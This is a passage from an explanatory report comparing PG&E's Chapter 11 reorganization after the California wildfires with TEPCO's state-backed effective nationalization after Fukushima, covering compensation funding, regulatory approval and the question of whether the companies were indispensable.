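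Half of book value is an assumption and may be too low. Morita thought the assets were worth more than their book value, because the accounts recorded them at their original cost. But he also expected buyers to worry about future losses, and the assets included wrecked reactors that nobody would want as well as a valuable grid serving Tokyo. The 4.5 trillion yen figure was also low. Morita expected damages of more than 10 trillion, and with claims of 10 trillion the victims' share falls to 55 percent at full book value and 14 percent at half. The percentages also leave out people whose losses came later. Takahashi, a cabinet official who wrote on the rescue for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume, pointed out that victims could not have claimed in a bankruptcy for damage that arose after the proceedings, and evacuees' losses were growing by the month.

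Takahashi also observed that a company's unlimited liability means liability up to whatever the company has. Strict liability entitled victims in both countries to full payment for the damage it covered, without having to prove fault, but it did not supply the money. The 120 billion yen set aside under the Japanese Act was less than 3 percent of the first compensation estimate, and PG&E's insurance for the two years of fires came to about 7 percent of the first estimate in its case. Unless someone paid the rest, the victims would not be fully compensated.

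## Reorganization: how Pacific Gas and Electric survived through bankruptcy

PG&E filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that covers reorganizations. In Chapter 11, a company's managers stay in charge under a judge's supervision and draw up a plan for what each group of creditors will get. Creditors whose rights the plan changes can vote on it, and the judge decides whether to confirm it. In a liquidation, a trustee would instead take control, sell the company's property, and distribute the proceeds. PG&E spent seventeen months in Chapter 11 and came out as the same company, still partly owned by its old shareholders, after settling the fire claims for $25.5 billion.

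### The filing and the halt to lawsuits

California law required PG&E to give fifteen days' notice before filing for bankruptcy, according to Cravath (2019), the law firm that advised the company. On January 28, 2019, the CPUC voted unanimously to exempt PG&E's bankruptcy loans from a longer approval process. ABC30's *PG&E officially files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* (2019) described the meeting as "raucous" and hastily announced. The utility and its parent company, PG&E Corporation, filed the next morning. Investors own shares in the parent, whose assets consist almost entirely of the utility.

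The loans, from a group of large banks, came to $5.5 billion. PG&E said the money would pay for essential maintenance and safety work during the case, Daily Energy Insider reported. Banks will lend to a bankrupt company because a judge can rank the new loans ahead of most of its older debts. PG&E also asked permission to continue paying wages and, according to the calendar of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court (2019), to pay what it already owed the exchanges where it traded gas and electricity. Like the fire debts, these debts dated from before the filing, but PG&E could hardly keep the power on without its workers and suppliers.

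The fire victims had to wait because a bankruptcy filing automatically stops nearly all lawsuits against the company. This rule, known as the automatic stay, keeps the first creditors to win in court from taking the company's assets before the others get to trial. Creditors instead bring their claims into a single case, which for PG&E went to Judge Dennis Montali in San Francisco. The courts can estimate what thousands of claims are worth together without trying each one.

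Montali made an exception for the Tubbs Fire, one of the most destructive fires of 2017. Cal Fire had concluded in January that PG&E was not at fault, so the claims might have been worth a great deal or nothing. Utility Dive reported that he let a few victims go to trial because a verdict would help with what he called the "imperfect method of estimating claims".

The investment firm BlueMountain Capital, a shareholder, said it was "deeply disappointed", according to Insurance Journal's *PG&E in California Files for Bankruptcy in Wake of Wildfire Liabilities* (2019). Shareholders had reason to worry because they are paid last in a bankruptcy.

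### AB 1054 and the deadline of June 30, 2020

In July 2019, less than six months into the case, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1054. It created the Wildfire Fund, which pays claims from fires that utility equipment starts. The California Public Utilities Commission expected the fund to hold about $21 billion, with ratepayers and utility shareholders each contributing roughly half.

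The fund covered only future fires, so it could not pay for the damage in Paradise. PG&E needed it because California's strict liability rule still applied, and another fire like the Camp Fire could have bankrupted the company again. PG&E could not rely on insurance instead. Its lawyer told a federal judge in May 2020 that the market for wildfire liability insurance in California "just doesn't really exist anymore", according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Achieves Bankruptcy Milestone as It Fights Probation Conditions*. He was explaining why tree-trimming contractors couldn't buy it, but a utility with PG&E's record was no safer to insure. Without the fund, PG&E would probably have struggled to borrow the money it needed to pay its creditors and leave bankruptcy.

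AB 1054 let PG&E into the fund only if it resolved its bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, under a plan that compensated the fire victims and that the CPUC had approved. The CPUC had to find the plan and the company's governance under it acceptable given PG&E's safety history, criminal probation and recent finances. The plan also had to fit the state's renewable energy requirements, be "neutral, on average" to ratepayers, and compensate them for anything they contributed.

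This gave the CPUC much more influence than its usual say over rates, but that influence was hard to use because AB 1054's deadline put pressure on the regulator as well as the company. If the commissioners rejected the plan or took too long, PG&E would stay bankrupt and outside the fund, and the victims would stay unpaid.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office gave shareholders more to lose from delay. Under an agreement that PG&E took to the bankruptcy court in March 2020, and that the court approved on April 9, a process to sell the company would begin if the judge had not confirmed a plan by June 30. In the same agreement, PG&E gave up the option of charging ratepayers for the 2017 and 2018 fire claims, which it had held open in case the CPUC turned down its preferred way of refinancing them. TURN, a consumer group that had fought PG&E on the point, credited the governor's office.

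Some critics thought the state had offered PG&E too much. Michael Aguirre, a lawyer for two PG&E customers who were suing over the fund, called it a "bailout" for private utilities at ratepayers' expense.

### The rival plans

For the first 120 days of a Chapter 11 case, only the company may propose a plan, and the judge can extend that period. Judge Montali extended PG&E's period to late September 2019. In June, a group of bondholders asked him to end it early so that they could propose their own plan. A group of insurers made the same request in July. The insurers had paid their policyholders' fire losses and could now claim the money from PG&E in the policyholders' place.

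Montali denied both motions on August 16. In his *Memorandum Decision Regarding Motions to Terminate Exclusivity* (2019), he wrote that he had expected to grant them. He had allowed competing plans in PG&E's previous bankruptcy, and both the CPUC and the governor's office favoured competition. But he decided that fire victims "should not need to wait for conclusion of expensive, lengthy and uncertain disputes" between financiers, and that PG&E's own proposal, with some coaxing, should work for everyone.

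Montali changed course on October 9, after the committee representing fire victims joined the bondholders in backing a rival plan. That plan would have provided $6.6 billion more for wildfire claims than PG&E's, which capped them at $19 billion. PG&E objected that hedge funds would get the company at a "huge discount", but Montali said he would "not second-guess the informed decision" of the bondholders and victims, Courthouse News reported. The bondholders included the investment firms Pimco and Elliott, according to Claims Journal.

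PG&E's shares fell 31 percent the next morning because investors feared that the rival plan would wipe them out, as Bloomberg News' *PG&E plunges on fear of total wipeout by rival bankruptcy plan* (2019) reported. At the time of the ruling, some 800,000 PG&E customers had no electricity. The company had shut it off that Wednesday because strong winds had raised the fire danger. Robert Gayda, a bankruptcy lawyer, told the trade magazine POWER that the most significant difference between the two plans seemed to be the money for wildfire claims.

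On December 13, PG&E amended its plan, and the victims' committee switched its support from the rival plan to PG&E's. The total for fire claims was now $25.5 billion, about what the rival plan would have provided if its extra $6.6 billion came on top of PG&E's earlier $19 billion. The comparison is rough, because the totals may not have covered identical claims and PG&E would pay part of its total in shares. Still, the committee had allied with people who mainly wanted to own the company, and the threat of a takeover seems to have raised PG&E's offer by about a third.

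The bondholders settled with PG&E on January 22, 2020. PG&E agreed to refinance $11.85 billion of debt, and the bondholders agreed to withdraw from the CPUC's proceeding and retract their filings. The CPUC let them leave but kept the filings. Elliott later led a group of them that sought $250 million from PG&E, claiming that it had promised to try to get them a share in its stock sale, but Montali ruled that the plan had ended their right to sue, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported.

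After January, the CPUC no longer had two plans to choose between. It had to judge whether PG&E's plan, the only one left, would make the company safer. Creditors had used the competition between the plans to get better terms, and they had no reason to continue it once they had them.

### What the plan paid and where the money came from

PG&E gave the following breakdown of the fire settlements in a statement that NS Energy (2020) reprinted.

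| Claimants | Settlement | Share of total | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual victims and some others, through the Fire Victim Trust | $13.5 billion | 53% | Half cash, half shares |
| Insurers and others that had paid fire claims | $11 billion | 43% | Cash |
| Cities, counties and other public bodies | $1 billion | 4% | Cash |

The Fire Victim Trust took over the victims' claims and would decide what each person received. PG&E would pay $5.4 billion in cash when the plan took effect and $1.35 billion later. The other $6.75 billion was in shares of the parent company, valued by an agreed formula, and PG&E warned in its statement that they could turn out to be worth more or less. Only the victims' settlement carried that risk, so the amount they received depended partly on the share price.

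The fire settlements made up less than half of a plan that Courthouse News valued at $57.6 billion. PG&E had $2.2 billion from its own insurance and planned to issue $9 billion of new shares. Large investors had promised to support the share sale in return for fees and shares. PG&E borrowed most of the rest through both the utility and the parent. The parent pledged its ownership of the utility as security for some of its debt, but a lender would still need the CPUC's permission to take control after a default.

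Refinancing the old bonds at lower interest rates saved money for ratepayers, whose bills cover that interest. PG&E estimated the savings at $1.4 billion over time, or about $700 million in present value, and asked to recover about $154 million in financing fees. The CPUC accepted this as neutral to ratepayers, provided that the final costs supported that conclusion. The CPUC barred PG&E from charging ratepayers for the lawyers and other professionals the company had hired for the bankruptcy.

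Because the money PG&E borrowed to pay fire claims had bought no wires or pipes, the interest would have to come out of shareholders' profits. PG&E promised to pay no dividend on its common stock until it had earned $6.2 billion, and said this would free about $4 billion to pay down debt and invest. It also planned to replace $6 billion of temporary debt with $7.5 billion of bonds once the bankruptcy was over. The bonds would be backed by a charge on customers' bills, a method called securitization. PG&E meant to cancel the charge each year with credits, which it would fund partly out of tax savings from its fire losses.

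TURN argued that these bonds would shift to ratepayers a cost that shareholders alone would otherwise bear, and that the whole plan depended on "very aggressive and optimistic assumptions". The commissioners answered that they could not predict the future. They left the bonds for a separate case and gave PG&E a five-year waiver from the normal limits on how much of a utility's funding may come from debt. Several parties wanted PG&E to issue $12 billion of new shares and its parent to borrow $3 billion less. The commissioners refused, in part because such a large change might disrupt the court's schedule.

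### How the CPUC came to approve the plan

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) opened its review at the end of September 2019, according to its *PG&E Bankruptcy*, but PG&E served its main testimony only on January 31, 2020, after the bondholders had settled. PG&E's opponents had three weeks to reply. Hearings ended on March 4, and on April 20 the CPUC published a proposed decision in PG&E's favour. The commissioners unanimously adopted it, with changes, on May 28.

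The commissioners conceded that the schedule left no time to discuss every detail in depth, and executive pay was one of the subjects they did not fully examine. AB 1054 called for pay that rewarded safety, and TURN objected that some of PG&E's proposed bonuses were based on how much safety work the company did, not on whether the work made anyone safer. The commissioners wrote that they "simply cannot adequately review, analyze and resolve" such objections in the time available. They still found that the pay plan "minimally and conditionally" met the law, and left the remaining issues for later.

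The commissioners also postponed larger questions. They called the parent company's operational value "at best questionable" but kept the company because the plan relied on its borrowing. They also put off a proposal to tie part of PG&E's earnings to its safety results. Several of its critics had asked for that delay, and the commissioners said the timeline would not have allowed them even to start on it.

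William Abrams, a Tubbs Fire survivor, told the commissioners that the deadline was PG&E's problem and that they should take as long as they needed. No other party agreed with him. San Francisco and a group of local power buyers suggested rejecting the plan but also offered conditions under which the CPUC could approve it.

PG&E's safety history should have been the hardest obstacle to approving the plan. AB 1054 required the CPUC to consider whether the plan was acceptable in light of that history, and the commissioners had called the company's recent record "dismal to abysmal". They reasoned that, "given that safety history", the key question was whether the plan and their own conditions would improve PG&E's performance. Their formal finding on the safety history is a single sentence stating that the plan was acceptable.

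The commissioners thus treated a test of PG&E's past record as a forecast of its future. AB 1054 seems to allow for a record so bad that the CPUC should refuse approval, but the commissioners took a worse record as a reason for stricter conditions, and it is hard to see what record would have led them to refuse. Refusing, however, would not have put a safer operator in charge of the network, at least in the short run. PG&E would have kept running it, still bankrupt and without the new conditions, and the commissioners stressed that victims could not be paid until the bankruptcy ended.

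Some conditions went further than PG&E wanted. PG&E had proposed an independent safety adviser, but the commissioners ordered a monitor who would report to them. PG&E had also wanted its own directors to decide whether executives should lose bonuses after a catastrophic fire, but the commissioners kept that decision for themselves. A new six-step enforcement process could end with the loss of PG&E's operating licence. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves PG&E's Reorganization Plan, Requiring Governance and Oversight Changes* (2020) quotes Commissioner Martha Guzman Aceves as saying that the decision, together with a bill then before the legislature, provided "the tools for replacing PG&E".

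PG&E had also asked the CPUC to rule out breaking it up or making it sell its gas business. The commissioners refused to limit their own authority. They ordered PG&E to state in the plan that the bankruptcy would not end any CPUC investigation or cancel any resulting liability, including for the Kincade Fire, which had broken out during the case. The commissioners could still return to the hard questions they had put off, but by then PG&E would already have its plan and its place in the fund.

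### Confirmation and exit

The bankruptcy court still had to confirm the plan, which divided creditors and shareholders into 34 classes. Classes whose rights the plan left intact, such as ordinary suppliers, had no vote because the law presumes that they accept. The classes of fire victims, insurers and public bodies all voted in favour. *Memorandum Decision Regarding Motion to Appoint an Examiner* (Montali, 2020) records that some victims alleged irregularities in the voting and asked for an examiner to investigate. One class, investors who said PG&E had defrauded them, had not accepted the plan, and a mediator was still working on that dispute when Montali ruled.

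Many victims were more troubled by the stock. The plan gave the Fire Victim Trust billions of dollars' worth but barely specified when and how the trust could sell it. A retired judge helped the two sides agree on terms during the confirmation proceedings.

On June 17, in his *Memorandum Decision* (2020), Montali announced that he would confirm the plan. He found that every dissenting creditor would get at least as much as in a liquidation, and that PG&E was unlikely to need another reorganization. He also wrote that rejecting the plan would leave tens of thousands of fire survivors and others "with no other options on the horizon". That was true by then, because the rival plan's backers had dropped it in January. Montali signed the order on June 20, and PG&E left bankruptcy on July 1, a day after AB 1054's deadline for resolving the case.

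### What the reorganization preserved and what it changed

The same two legal entities came out of bankruptcy, but without the old fire claims. A court order in the plan, called a channeling injunction, sent those claims to the trusts and other funds created to pay them and barred claimants from suing PG&E. The utility kept its licence to operate, subject to the new enforcement process.

PG&E's workers did fairly well. The company kept its pension obligations and union agreements, and extended its contract with the electrical workers' union by four years, with annual raises and job security. It also kept all its contracts to buy power, although a company in Chapter 11 can often drop contracts it no longer wants. Renewable energy producers depended on these contracts, and keeping them helped PG&E meet AB 1054's climate condition.

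The old shareholders also kept a stake, though the new shares diluted it. They might have lost everything under the bondholders' plan. Shareholders can normally keep something only if the creditors ahead of them are paid in full or agree to accept less. PG&E met that requirement by settling the fire claims for a fixed sum and winning the claimants' votes. A group of shareholders had proposed the plan jointly with the company (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, *Order Confirming Debtors' and Shareholder Proponents' Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization*, 2020).

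PG&E's leadership changed more than the company did. John Simon was interim chief executive when PG&E filed for bankruptcy, and Bill Johnson had the job by the time of the CPUC's hearings. The directors had served less than a year when the CPUC set out a presumption that new people should replace them. Directors who wanted to stay had to pass the same review as new candidates, and at least half the board had to live in California. PG&E had argued that it would lose "continuity and institutional knowledge" if it replaced all of them. The victims' committee replied that directors so new had little of either.

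## Effective nationalization: how TEPCO survived by avoiding bankruptcy

TEPCO never sought court protection from its creditors, so no judge supervised its rescue. Banks carried it through the first weeks after the accident, and a new state-backed body began funding its compensation payments in late 2011. In July 2012 that body bought a majority of TEPCO's voting rights. TEPCO's lenders never had to write off any of its debt.

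### The emergency loans of March 2011

TEPCO was short of cash before it had paid any compensation. It had 366.5 billion yen at the end of 2010, according to CNIC, and in the financial year starting in April 2011 it had to repay 500 billion yen of bonds and buy 800 billion yen of fuel. After the meltdowns it could not expect investors to buy new bonds. Dow Jones Newswires' *Tepco Seeks $25 Billion Loans As Future Liability Questions Remain* (2011) reported that on March 23 TEPCO was seeking loans of about 2 trillion yen, though nobody yet knew how the company and the government would split the compensation.

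By the end of the month, eight financial institutions had lent TEPCO 1.865 trillion yen. Sumitomo Mitsui provided 600 billion, Mizuho 500 billion and Mitsubishi UFJ 300 billion. The loans were unsecured, ran for three to ten years and carried the same interest rate as before the accident.

Lenders would normally charge much more for such a risk. CNIC connects the terms with a remark attributed to Kazuo Matsunaga, then a deputy minister at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which oversaw the power companies. He reportedly said that the ministry must not "shirk responsibility" and that he would like financial institutions to help. The remark was not a guarantee, and CNIC reports the connection as hearsay, but it would explain why the banks offered a nearly bankrupt company its old rate. The loans also gave the banks more reason to keep TEPCO out of bankruptcy, because they now had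 another 1.865 trillion yen at stake and would have ranked behind the bondholders.

### The bargaining over who should pay

By mid-April, newspapers were describing possible rescue schemes. Kelly and Dolan (2011), in *Japan Plans State-Backed Insurer to Save TEPCO*, summarized two of them. One would have capped TEPCO's liability at between 2 trillion and 3.8 trillion yen and used money from the government and other utilities to cover more. Under the other, a state-backed fund would pay victims first, and TEPCO would repay it through dividends on new shares. The head of the power companies' federation pointed out that existing law did not require other nuclear operators to get involved.

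Bankers, officials and TEPCO executives negotiated the company's bailout in private, according to Global Insolvency's *Inside Tepco's Bailout*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation based on interviews with a dozen people involved. The negotiators shut out Wall Street banks that had proposed a tougher restructuring, modelled on the 2009 bankruptcy of General Motors, and some Japanese officials who wanted a market-driven restructuring or outright nationalization.

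TEPCO formally asked for aid on May 10, and the government replied the same day with six conditions, listed in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gov't plans to supervise TEPCO management for over 10 yrs*. TEPCO had to agree to pay compensation without limit, cut costs as far as it could, let an outside panel investigate its management, and seek "cooperation" from all its stakeholders, including its lenders. Ministers approved the outline of a rescue on May 13.

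That day, Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, said he did not think the public would support using public money unless banks forgave some of the loans they had made before the disaster, GPS Daily's *Japan moves to secure 'too big to fail' TEPCO* (2011) reported. He reasoned that lenders had already factored the risk of an accident into those loans, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fukushima Daiichi* (2011). He considered the emergency loans different because the banks had made them after the accident.

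The comments angered the bankers. Katsunori Nagayasu, the president of Mitsubishi UFJ, said there was "something wrong" about them and that lenders could hardly discuss forgiving loans before they had fully assessed TEPCO's finances, according to Solar Daily's *Moody's downgrades Japan's TEPCO* (2011). Shares in Sumitomo Mitsui fell 4 percent. Other officials denied that the government had asked for a waiver, according to the headline of Fox Business' *Japan officials deny asking for Tepco loan waiver*.

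A bank analyst, Yoshinobu Yamada, raised a more practical objection in Eco-Business' *Japan says Tepco lenders must share burden*. He said that if banks wrote off old loans, they would have to treat TEPCO as more likely to default and could not lend it more. Edano had the better argument about fairness, but TEPCO needed new loans to buy fuel, and the banks could refuse to make them. PG&E also needed new loans, and got them because a bankruptcy judge could rank them ahead of most of its old ones. By keeping TEPCO out of bankruptcy court, the government gave up the usual way of cutting old debts while attracting new loans.

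Banri Kaieda, the trade minister, said that the scheme was "not meant as a bailout of Tepco" and that its purpose was to pay victims quickly and keep the power on. But Claims Journal reported that the scheme was also designed to protect TEPCO's bondholders and keep its shares listed.

Morita proposed letting TEPCO go bankrupt while the state set up a separate fund to guarantee what the company owed the victims. Bondholders and banks would have had no such guarantee. If TEPCO's assets had sold for half of book value, the fund would have had to cover about 3.6 trillion yen of the victims' 4.5 trillion yen in claims. The government's scheme instead required TEPCO to remain solvent, which meant paying all its creditors, including the bondholders and banks. However, the government expected the power companies to repay its aid over time, whereas Morita's plan would have needed a separate levy to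 recover money from them.

### How 100 yen travels through the rescue scheme

In August 2011, parliament passed the rescue law, which created a single state-backed body, the Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation (the Facilitation Corporation). Article 41 of Japanese Law Translation's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011) allows the Facilitation Corporation to help a nuclear operator with grants, loans, guarantees, or purchases of the operator's bonds or shares. The grants can cover only compensation above the 120 billion yen that the operator already had to have available.

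Suppose TEPCO owes an evacuee 100 yen beyond that first 120 billion. The money reaches the evacuee in four steps:

1. The government has already given the Facilitation Corporation special bonds, which pay no interest and which the Corporation may not sell or pledge.
2. The Corporation hands in 100 yen of these bonds, and the government must promptly pay it 100 yen in cash.
3. The Corporation grants the 100 yen to TEPCO.
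4. TEPCO pays the evacuee.

When an evacuee receives 100 yen in compensation this way, the government is 100 yen poorer and TEPCO has neither gained nor lost. The bonds can be exchanged for state cash a portion at a time. Because nobody can trade them, the government could promise trillions of yen without selling that many bonds to investors at once.

The government is supposed to get the money back more slowly. Each year, every company that runs a commercial reactor or a plant for reprocessing spent fuel pays the Corporation a general contribution. TEPCO also pays a special contribution. After covering its losses, the Corporation passes its annual surplus to the Treasury until it has repaid the amount the government paid out on the bonds.

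In May 2011 a government simulation, reported by Claims Journal, assumed 5 trillion yen of compensation. TEPCO would pay 200 billion yen a year for 13 years, or 2.6 trillion in total, and the other utilities would pay the rest. Of each 100 yen paid to an evacuee, TEPCO would pay back 52, at 4 yen a year, and the other utilities, which had nothing to do with the accident, would pay back 48. All of the companies could try to recover the cost from their customers.

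The Treasury would still lose a little because it charges no interest. If the government could borrow at 1 percent and got the 100 yen back in 13 equal annual payments, those payments would be worth about 93 yen at the time of the grant. A longer repayment period or a higher borrowing rate would increase the loss.

The Act does not fix these proportions or the length of repayment. The Corporation sets each year's contributions with the minister's approval. TEPCO's special contribution must be as high as possible without endangering the electricity supply, and the general contributions must not place an extreme burden on customers. If funding the Corporation through contributions would do serious harm, Article 68 allows the government to give the Corporation money outright. *Tokyo Shimbun*, a newspaper critical of the rescue, wrote in an editorial that such provisions gave TEPCO "life-support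 equipment that can never fail" (translated in *Tokyo Shimbun's Devastating Critique of Fukushima Compensation Bill*, Asia-Pacific Journal, 2012).

The government described the general contributions as mutual insurance, but companies normally pay for insurance before an accident. Morita called the arrangement a loss-sharing scheme, since the other utilities started paying after TEPCO's plant had melted down. *Distributing the Costs of Nuclear Core Melts* (Kanamori and Kåberger, 2019) interprets the contributions more favorably, as a premium that the state could have charged all along but collected late. But that doesn't explain why a utility with safer plants should pay for TEPCO's accident.

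### Why the scheme used a grant

A loan would have given TEPCO the cash to pay victims but left it insolvent on paper. A company that borrows 100 yen adds 100 yen to both its cash and its debt, so its net assets do not change. Once it pays out the cash as compensation, only the debt remains. A grant creates no debt and counts as income, which offsets the cost of compensation.

The difference was large enough to determine whether TEPCO was solvent. TEPCO's *Comprehensive Special Business Plan (Outline)* (2012) put compensation at 2.5463 trillion yen, the amount the company said it could reasonably estimate at that stage. TEPCO subtracted the 120 billion yen it had already received under the 1961 Act and requested a grant for the remainder. The table applies these amounts to TEPCO's net assets in March 2011, ignoring its other gains and losses.

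| Trillion yen | Aid as a loan | Aid as a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets in March 2011 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Compensation | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Payment under the 1961 Act | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Effect of the state's aid on net assets | 0 | +2.4 |
| Net assets afterwards | −0.8 | 1.6 |

TEPCO could apply for a larger grant whenever the compensation estimate rose, so in principle compensation could no longer make it insolvent. The government had planned this from the start. Clifford Chance's *Fukushima* (2011), a law firm's briefing on the government's proposals, said that the aid would have no upper limit and that the operator would get whatever it needed to avoid insolvency.

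Kanamori and Kåberger object that the arrangement hid public spending. The government paid the money out of its energy budget but, they argue, did not acknowledge most of it as a cost to the state because it assumed it would get the money back. They conclude that the complexity and lack of transparency make "public debate and democratic control difficult or impossible".

The grant kept TEPCO solvent because it was not a loan. TEPCO owed no fixed sum, only whatever contribution the Corporation set each year in light of TEPCO's earnings, and owing the full amount would have made it insolvent. The state had therefore spent the money, though it could expect to get it back because regional monopolies with captive customers were good candidates to repay. The scheme depended on the government's accounts treating the money as a repayable advance while TEPCO's accounts did not treat it as a debt.

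The government kept some leverage through Article 47 of the Act, which lets the minister demand reports from TEPCO and order it to carry out its approved plan. That power lasts until TEPCO needs no more grants and the Treasury has recovered everything it paid out on the bonds.

### The special business plans

To draw on the bonds, TEPCO had to write a special business plan with the Facilitation Corporation and get the minister's approval. The plan had to set out the compensation TEPCO expected to pay, the costs it would cut, how its managers would take responsibility for the accident, and what it would ask of its lenders and shareholders. The minister could approve the plan only if TEPCO was making its "utmost efforts" to find the money itself.

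The government approved the first plan in November 2011, along with an initial 900 billion yen, as DW's *Tepco bailout* (2011) reported. This was an emergency plan that TEPCO promised to replace by the following spring. The second plan, approved on May 9, 2012, committed TEPCO to cut costs by 3.365 trillion yen over ten years. The largest part, 1.2758 trillion, would come from reducing staff, pay and benefits. TEPCO would also sell 707.4 billion yen of property, securities and subsidiaries. All the directors and auditors would resign, most of them permanently, and give up their retirement payments.

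### Why grants were not enough

The grants covered compensation but not TEPCO's other losses. With its nuclear plants shut down, TEPCO had to burn more gas, coal and oil, and it still had to maintain the grid and repay bonds. Its net assets fell from 2.6364 trillion yen at the end of 2010 to 527.4 billion yen in March 2012, according to TEPCO's *Notice Regarding Issuance of Preferred Shares by Third Party Allotment* (2012). Its cash fell by more than half in a year, to 984.9 billion yen, even after the emergency loans. TEPCO expected to lose another 105 billion yen the next year despite a planned rate increase, and warned that its liabilities might exceed its assets.

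The banks were counting on TEPCO to raise its rates. In December 2011, Mizuho's president refused to waive its loans to TEPCO, mainly because the company would not become insolvent if it charged customers more, The Asahi Shimbun's *Mizuho* reported. But GEPR's March 2012 commentary *What to Do about Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO)* argued for temporary nationalization, partly because the public was unlikely to accept higher rates, or the restart of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, while the same people ran the company.

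The government was divided over nationalization. In February 2012, Edano, by then the industry minister, warned TEPCO against submitting a plan that asked for capital without giving the government proportionate voting rights, according to a press conference transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2012). According to Morita, the Finance Ministry opposed nationalization because the state might then become responsible for the wrecked reactors and any further compensation.

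### The share purchase of July 2012

On July 31, 2012, the Facilitation Corporation paid TEPCO 1 trillion yen for new preferred shares, made up of 1.6 billion Class A shares with voting rights and 340 million Class B shares without them. The Class A shares gave it 50.11 percent of the votes, enough to choose the directors. The Japan Times' *Tepco to be nationalized on July 25 with ¥1 trillion transaction* (2012) reported that it could raise this to 75.84 percent by converting the Class B shares.

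For those percentages to be right, the 340 million Class B shares would have to convert into about 3.4 billion voting shares, or ten for each one. Japanese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. If the Class B shares were converted, the Corporation could make those decisions alone. The 54.69 percent stake that some accounts say the state bought in TEPCO includes the non-voting shares.

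The Corporation borrowed the trillion yen from banks with a government guarantee, according to Kanamori and Kåberger. Newspapers called it taxpayers' money, though it did not come directly from taxes. Taxpayers would have to pay if the shares lost value and the Corporation could not repay its loans. TEPCO used the money mainly to run its business, including buying fuel and paying interest to its own banks.

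TEPCO's lenders also had to contribute, but in a way that suited them better than Edano's suggestion. They took on more risk but did not have to forgive any debt. The plan asked them to keep renewing their old loans until March 2015 and to provide about 1 trillion yen in additional credit, part of which would replace repayments that TEPCO had made in the months after the accident.

### What effective nationalization means

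When the Facilitation Corporation's payment arrived, Japan Today's *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control* described TEPCO as "effectively nationalised". TEPCO's president preferred the term "temporary public control". Edano expected the control to last for a "considerably long period of time". Effective nationalization here means that the state controls a company through a majority of its votes, while the company stays listed, with private shareholders. The table compares it with three other ways to rescue a failing company.

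| Type of rescue | Who chooses the directors | What old shareholders keep | What happens to old loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective nationalization | The state, as majority voter | Their shares, diluted | The company still owes them in full |
| Full nationalization | The state, as sole owner | Nothing, or a payment for their shares | The company still owes them, unless a law or a deal reduces them |
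| Loan guarantee | The existing shareholders | All their shares, undiluted | The state pays the guaranteed loans if the company can't |
| Bankruptcy reorganization | Whoever owns the shares under the plan | What the law and the creditors ahead of them allow | A court-approved plan can reduce or replace them |

In May 2011, TEPCO seemed to have escaped nationalization, according to World Nuclear News' *Deal struck over Tepco compensation plan*. The state would fund its compensation payments and supervise the company without owning it. The government asked for voting rights only after TEPCO had lost most of its net assets.

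The majority of votes gave the state one new power, the choice of TEPCO's directors. The minister could already reject the company's plan, withhold money and issue orders, but if the same managers rewrote a rejected plan, they would still decide what to propose. Under the 2012 plan, outsiders would form most of TEPCO's board, and staff from the Facilitation Corporation would work in a new department that reported directly to the chairman and the president.

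### What the state acquired and what it left to private shareholders

Through the Facilitation Corporation, the state acquired the usual features of ownership, including control over TEPCO's managers, a share of its profits, the right to sell that share, and the risk of losing what it had paid. Only control was immediately useful. TEPCO had suspended its dividends, so the shares produced no income, and the Corporation could not have sold a trillion yen's worth without giving up control.

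Private shareholders lost control and, for the time being, their dividends. The new shares also diluted their claim on any future profit, as happened at PG&E. But they could still sell their shares on the stock exchange, and if TEPCO recovered, they would benefit alongside the state. Like shareholders in any corporation, they could lose what they had paid for their shares but did not have to pay the company's debts.

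The state took control of TEPCO without taking over its liabilities, so TEPCO still owed the compensation and had to dismantle the reactors. In Article 2 of the 2011 Act, the state accepts only a "social responsibility" for having promoted nuclear power, which victims can't sue to enforce. The state therefore wasn't legally liable for the compensation, even though it had agreed to fund it without limit. This partly addressed the Finance Ministry's worry about nationalization, although a government that chooses a company's directors can't easily let it stop paying evacuees.

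TEPCO's victims were better off than PG&E's in one respect, because they received money. PG&E paid half of its settlement with individual fire victims in shares, so they depended on the company's recovery. At TEPCO, the state held the new shares and took the risk that they would fall in value. From 2014, the government planned to pay for decontamination around Fukushima by selling TEPCO shares at a profit, as Kanamori and Kåberger describe. This gave the state the same interest in a high share price as TEPCO's private shareholders.

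## Indispensability: why neither state let the company go

Millions of customers need electricity, but that doesn't prove that the company supplying it had to survive, as people argued in defense of both rescues. Something is indispensable if nobody can replace it within the time its users can do without it. The electricity service, the network and plants, the staff who know how to run them, and the company with its owners may not all meet that test.

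Some customers can't do without electricity for even an hour. A network takes decades to build, so any new operator would have to take over the existing one. Staff know things about particular lines and valves that aren't in the company's records, but they could work for a new employer the day after a takeover. Shares in PG&E and TEPCO change hands every trading day without affecting the supply. The need for electricity is therefore a reason to keep the network running, probably with much the same workers, but keeping the same company and owners requires a separate justification.

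In *東電支援スキームと首都圏電力問題*, slides written while Japan's ministers were still settling the TEPCO scheme, Yanagawa (柳川) similarly separated the questions of who should supply Tokyo, who should pay the victims, and how to handle the company's financial failure. He thought the government had to set energy policy and might have to share the compensation, but that the case for intervening in the company's failure was the least clear. He would have settled supply and compensation before deciding whether to intervene in the failure. The government instead dealt with all three at once by keeping TEPCO solvent.

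### How long customers can do without power

In October 2019, with PG&E in bankruptcy, California let the company black out much of its territory. Strong, dry winds were coming, and PG&E switched off lines that they might break or push into trees. About 738,000 customer accounts in 35 counties lost power between October 9 and 12. Later that month PG&E announced a second large shutoff, for 940,000 accounts.

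The shutoffs probably prevented fires. PG&E recorded 662 cases of damage during four of its shutoffs that October. According to a risk analysis that the CPUC presented in 2021, 560 of them would probably have started a fire if the lines had been live. But the shutoffs also endangered customers who depended on ventilators and dialysis machines at home, and PG&E used its list of over 30,000 medically vulnerable customers only to contact them. One man who relied on oxygen died 12 minutes after the power went out in his area, though the timing doesn't prove that the outage killed him.

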